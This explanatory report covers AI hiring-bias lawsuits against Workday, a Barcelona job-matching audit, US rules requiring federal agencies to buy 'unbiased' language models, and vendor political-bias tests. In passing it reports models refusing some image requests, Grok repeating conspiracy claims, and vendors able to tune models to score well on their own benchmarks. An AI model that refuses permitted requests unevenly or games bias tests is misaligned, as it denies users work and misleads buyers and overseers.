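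The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law since the case began. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the EEOC supported Mobley. An executive order of April 2025 then led the agency to stop enforcing disparate impact. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 and the EEOC's vote to rescind its guidelines went further, but neither removes disparate impact from Title VII. A worker must still file a complaint with the EEOC before suing under that law, but can sue even if the agency declines to act.

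Mobley's case shows that these private claims can still proceed. In March 2026, Lin let disparate-impact claims against Workday go forward, as Law360's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026) reports. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring such claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could eventually reject the age claim. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held that this law protects only existing employees from disparate impact.

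Plaintiffs can also sue under state law, which neither the executive order nor the Justice Department's opinion changes. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. An employer there could not avoid liability by blaming its vendor's software, and under Lin's reading of California law, a vendor might not be able to shift liability to the employer. Employers and vendors therefore both have reason to want real test results, whatever the federal agencies do.

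### When the parts pass and the process fails

Good results for one tool may not describe the whole hiring process, because an application might pass through software from several vendors before a recruiter opens it. The complaint alleges that Workday's software also connects employers to pymetrics, the hiring-test company whose models passed an audit and later showed adverse impact in some jobs. Workday says the connector is only a bridge to other companies' AI.

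Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that testing each part separately can miss discrimination that arises from the combination. A program that reads résumés might record career breaks equally accurately for men and women. A ranking model might treat the sexes alike when tested on résumés without breaks. If an employer connects the two and the ranking model marks down breaks, women will do worse wherever they have more of them. The argument rests on a review of research and law, not new measurements, but simple arithmetic supports a related point. When each stage's selection rate covers only the people who reached it, the impact ratios multiply:

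Overall ratio = ratio at stage 1 × ratio at stage 2 × ratio at stage 3

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs at a large company:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software finds a match | 800 of 1,000 | 720 of 1,000 | 0.90 |
| A second program ranks them high enough | 400 of 800 | 324 of 720 | 0.90 |
| A recruiter puts them on the shortlist | 100 of 400 | 73 of 324 | 0.90 |
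| Whole process | 100 of 1,000 | 73 of 1,000 | 0.73 |

Both vendors could truthfully report that their product meets the four-fifths rule, and so could the recruiter, but the process as a whole does not meet it.

Galdón-Clavell studied a real process of this kind at Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which matches job seekers with employers. Staff there turn an employer's requirements into search terms, search a commercial platform called TalentClue, and choose a shortlist from the results. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from 2017 to 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists for different kinds of job were less even:

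| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Women did about as well as men in the lowest-paid and part-time jobs, but clearly worse in full-time and better-paid ones. The gap in shortlisting fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented attempt to reduce it. Galdón-Clavell concludes that agencies should monitor outcomes continuously. Auditing firms such as hers, Eticas, could profit from providing this service.

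The audit cannot establish whether the platform, the staff or the mix of candidates caused the gaps. It had no data on skills or experience, and 24% of the records did not include gender. TalentClue did not reveal how its matching works or share any fairness tests, so nobody knows whether the platform would have passed on its own. A test of its ranking would also have missed the filters that let staff select candidates by sex and age, and the agency kept no record of when staff used them.

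## The US government's demand for unbiased language models

The Barcelona audit measured bias by counting the women and men on each shortlist. Since July 2025, the US government has required the language models it buys to be unbiased, by which it means truthful and politically neutral. These qualities are harder to measure, and they overlap only partly with equal treatment of demographic groups. For example, a model could answer political questions evenly and still score the same résumé differently under a different name.

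### The two principles

President Trump set the requirement in Executive Order 14319 of 23 July 2025. Under the order, published as the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
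- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Under the exception at the end, vendors can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. A vendor that gave its model a political slant and disclosed it might satisfy that requirement, though not the demand for neutrality just before it.

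The order gives three examples of the problem without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but produced them for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even if doing so was necessary to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

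The government argues that it should hesitate to regulate what private companies sell, but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. A customer may specify what it wants, and an agency that uses a chatbot to answer citizens' questions has good reason to keep the developer's politics out of the answers.

But the order defines DEI very broadly. The definition includes discrimination by race or sex, so it would presumably cover the models that favoured Black candidates in the résumé tests described earlier. It also includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism, which a model may need to discuss to answer a factual question.

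### What a vendor has to supply

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, covers nearly every language model an agency buys, regardless of use. The main exceptions are national security systems, free open-source models, and tools that contractors use for their own administration.

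Agencies must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and some test scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be a general inbox

None of these has to include the result of a bias test. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask about the system prompt, the content filters, any training done abroad, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. It may ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests. The memorandum gives the example of testing pairs of prompts on political topics.

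Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights (the numbers set during training). Without the weights, an agency can still question the model and compare its answers, but it can't examine the model's internals the way Karvonen and Marks did.

M-26-04 does not require vendors to have their models tested by anyone outside the company. Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the memo also does not ban any particular model and only requires vendors to provide information.

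Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must put the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, add them to existing contracts before extending them. They should also make the requirements a condition of payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, if an agency terminates a contract after giving the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the model. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

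### From principles to contract terms

Some agencies missed the March deadline by months. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), which tells contracting officers how to apply M-26-04, is dated 8 May. HUD, the federal housing department, has issued its own instruction. The Pentagon followed with a memo on 20 October. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the memo's template wording for choosing which documents to request, for inviting bids and for the contract. Compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risks of a purchase.

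In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already called for "objectively truthful AI capabilities" as part of the Pentagon's AI strategy, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary, objected that the strategy made "model objectivity" a primary standard for purchases without defining it.

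The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, found the principles hard to put into a contract. It published two drafts of a standard clause before issuing one in the autumn:

| Version | What the vendor must do | Ideological neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure the system follows the principles | Required, with DEI named as a dogma |
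| June 2026 draft | Ensure that it follows them | Required, without naming DEI |
| Clause in force from 19 October 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually and objectively | No explicit duty, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the executive order in one respect. It banned partisan judgments in a model's output but left out the order's exception for judgments the user had asked for. Read literally, the ban might have applied to a model built to write one-sided speeches on request.

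The June draft removed the reference to "commercial efforts", so a contractor could no longer excuse a violation by pointing to its AI supplier's usual practices, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The draft also listed ways a slant might get into a model, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and the system prompt. It gave vendors written notice and time to fix a problem before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

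Many contractors resell or build on a model they did not make. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells document software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have had to vouch for an AI supplier whose standard terms it could not negotiate. In August, a coalition of contractors told GSA that firms in this position "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir, which supplies software platforms to the government, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

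GSA gave way on much of this. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the October clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments. But it lets the government run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and other factors of its choosing, and suspend use of a model at any time. Vendors must also report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias in the output. A vendor would have to test each version to know whether bias had increased, and guess which measure of bias GSA meant.

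Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, responded to the change with "Hallelujah" and said the change reflected how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but worried that officials could label content they disliked "ideological" and refuse to work with the vendor. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports both comments and adds that vendors must still explain their testing methods on request.

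The executive order still directs agencies to include both principles in their contracts, so an agency that relies only on GSA's clause may need to add its own terms on neutrality. GSA planned to add the clause to its main long-term contracts on 6 November and follow with formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

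Two large vendors published tests of political bias in the autumn of 2025, after the order but before M-26-04. OpenAI described its test that October in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*:

1. OpenAI chose 100 topics and prepared five questions on each, ranging from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative in wording.
2. The model under test answered all of the roughly 500 questions.
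3. A second model, GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for bias. It looked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions pulled the answers away from neutrality more than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed any sign of political bias.

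That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because most ChatGPT responses aren't about politics. If one in 200 were, for example, a rate of 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, from November 2025, used paired prompts. Each pair makes the same request from opposing political positions, for example an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and another against them. The test had 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as essays, analysis and humour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three questions:

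- Did the model help both sides equally, with similar depth, engagement and evidence?
- Did it acknowledge opposing arguments?
- Did it refuse?

The main score is the share of pairs that the grader considered even-handed:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
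| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% |

Chance could explain a one-point gap between models. With 1,350 independent pairs, the difference between 95% and 94% gives a z-score of only about 1.1. The gap between Llama 4 and the others is far too large for chance to explain.

In both tests the vendor chose the questions, wrote the grading instructions and used its own model as the grader. Anthropic also checked its results with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual cases, while human raters agreed with one another on 85%. This is good evidence that the grading is consistent but weaker evidence that it is neutral, since two models trained on much of the same text could share a slant. Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions, so critics can change them and run the test again.

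Both companies have since released newer models. The résumé tests showed that results for one version poorly predict results for the next, so an agency buying a model now should ask for scores for that exact version, tested with the system prompt the agency will use.

### Why an even-handed answer may be inaccurate

Paired prompts measure whether a model treats two sides alike. They work well when people disagree about values, such as how to weigh privacy against security. No fact settles such a question, so a model that writes a lively essay for one side and a reluctant one for the other shows a preference the user did not ask for.

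When one side has its facts wrong, treating both sides equally conflicts with accuracy. For example, one prompt might ask a model to explain why human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, and another might ask why it is not.

| The model's response | Even-handed? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally persuasive essays | Yes | Only one of them |
| Two equally persuasive essays, both with invented statistics | Yes | Neither |
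| Refuses both requests | Yes | Makes no claim |
| Explains the evidence in the first case and corrects the premise in the second | No | Yes |

The last response is the best one under the truth-seeking principle, but a grader looking for similar depth and engagement could mark it down. A vendor that trains its model to score higher might make it less frank about the evidence. Test designers can reduce this problem by choosing topics where people disagree mainly about values, but then a buyer can't learn from the score how the model handles political falsehoods.

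The executive order's two principles can conflict in the same way. An official might ask a model what research has found about racial discrimination in hiring. A truthful answer could include the 2004 experiment in which employers favoured applicants with distinctively white names, and might discuss unconscious bias as one possible explanation, but the order lists unconscious bias among the concepts of DEI. The order can reasonably be read as forbidding manipulated answers, not accurate reports of research. However, a vendor can't be sure that every contracting officer will read it that way, and the safest commercial choice may be to make the model say less.

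Testing accuracy requires a different method, which is to ask the model questions whose answers experts can check and record how often it is wrong or overconfident. M-26-04 allows agencies to ask for such scores, but it does not explain what a model should do when an accurate answer favours one party.

### Self-assessment and the complaint about Grok

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, supports the aim of unbiased government AI but thinks the rules are too weak to achieve it. Her main objection in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) is that vendors evaluate their own models, even though they can tune a model to do well on a popular benchmark and benefit from a good result. An earlier OMB memorandum on buying AI calls for independent evaluation, but M-26-04 does not mention it.

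The government has two partial answers. M-26-04 supplements the earlier memorandum rather than replacing it, and GSA's October clause, issued after Hickok wrote, gives the government the right to run its own tests. Those tests could improve on vendors' scores if GSA runs them. But the March draft would have let GSA keep its test questions and methods secret, and the June draft required GSA to reveal them only if it took action against a vendor for bias. Secrecy makes it harder for a vendor to train for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the test is neutral.

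Hickok also criticises the lenient treatment of existing contracts, since most of the big developers already had one. xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency. The financial penalties mean little at such prices, because the October clause caps a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a model at 25% of the order, or about ten cents on a 42-cent order. Losing later, larger contracts would be a much greater threat.

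Her third complaint is that reports of bad answers go to the vendor, which has a reason to play them down. M-26-04 is somewhat better on this point than she suggests, because it also requires agencies to set up a process for their own staff to report violations. That process does not help a member of the public who gets a false answer from an agency's chatbot.

Hickok is less convincing when she argues that language models have no mechanism for determining whether something is true. They can search for sources and cite them, and M-26-04 allows agencies to ask about this feature. A model with this feature still makes mistakes, but a buyer can check its citations.

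A coalition that includes Hickok's group has challenged the government's use of Grok under the order, telling OMB that buying or deploying it violated the requirement for neutral and objective AI. The coalition cited Grok's output, which included claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and apparent scepticism about the Holocaust's death toll. Hickok wrote that, as of March 2026, the administration had not acted on the complaint and was expanding its use of Grok, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh".

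Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test of even-handedness. The answers in the complaint may have come from other versions or settings, but the test was not designed to detect such answers. A model that helps Democrats and Republicans equally well with their essays can still repeat a conspiracy theory when asked about South Africa.

### Whether vendors changed their models

Vendors' objections to guaranteeing neutrality had their clearest effect on the contract, where GSA replaced that duty with one to make reasonable efforts to be factual. A GSA spokesperson said the revised clause reflected the agency's engagement with commenters.

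Changes to the models are much harder to attribute to the government. OpenAI's 30% improvement came with GPT-5, which it released on 7 August 2025, only 15 days after Trump signed the order. Most of the work on GPT-5 must have been finished by then, so the order can hardly have caused much of the improvement. OpenAI may have expected political pressure earlier, or simply thought that users preferred a neutral chatbot. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 95%, two days before GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 94%, in late September. I see no sign in these scores that the order made the later model more even-handed, although the two models also differ in other ways.

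The order more plausibly affected what vendors published. Both tests appeared within four months of it, while agencies were waiting for instructions on what evidence to request. But this is an inference from timing, and the vendors' tests may also have influenced the government. M-26-04 suggested testing political prompt pairs a month after Anthropic published such a test.

xAI's documents moved in the opposite direction. Its model card for Grok 4, which it published only after the model's release, acknowledged political bias. According to Hickok, the card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias".

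Researchers could measure the order's effect by running the same questions on model versions from before and after July 2025. They would also need access to the versions that agencies use, which may differ from the public ones. For example, a vendor could add a system prompt telling the model to avoid political opinions only for federal customers. Hickok notes that the public doesn't know what "government versions" companies have supplied, or how they performed in any tests.
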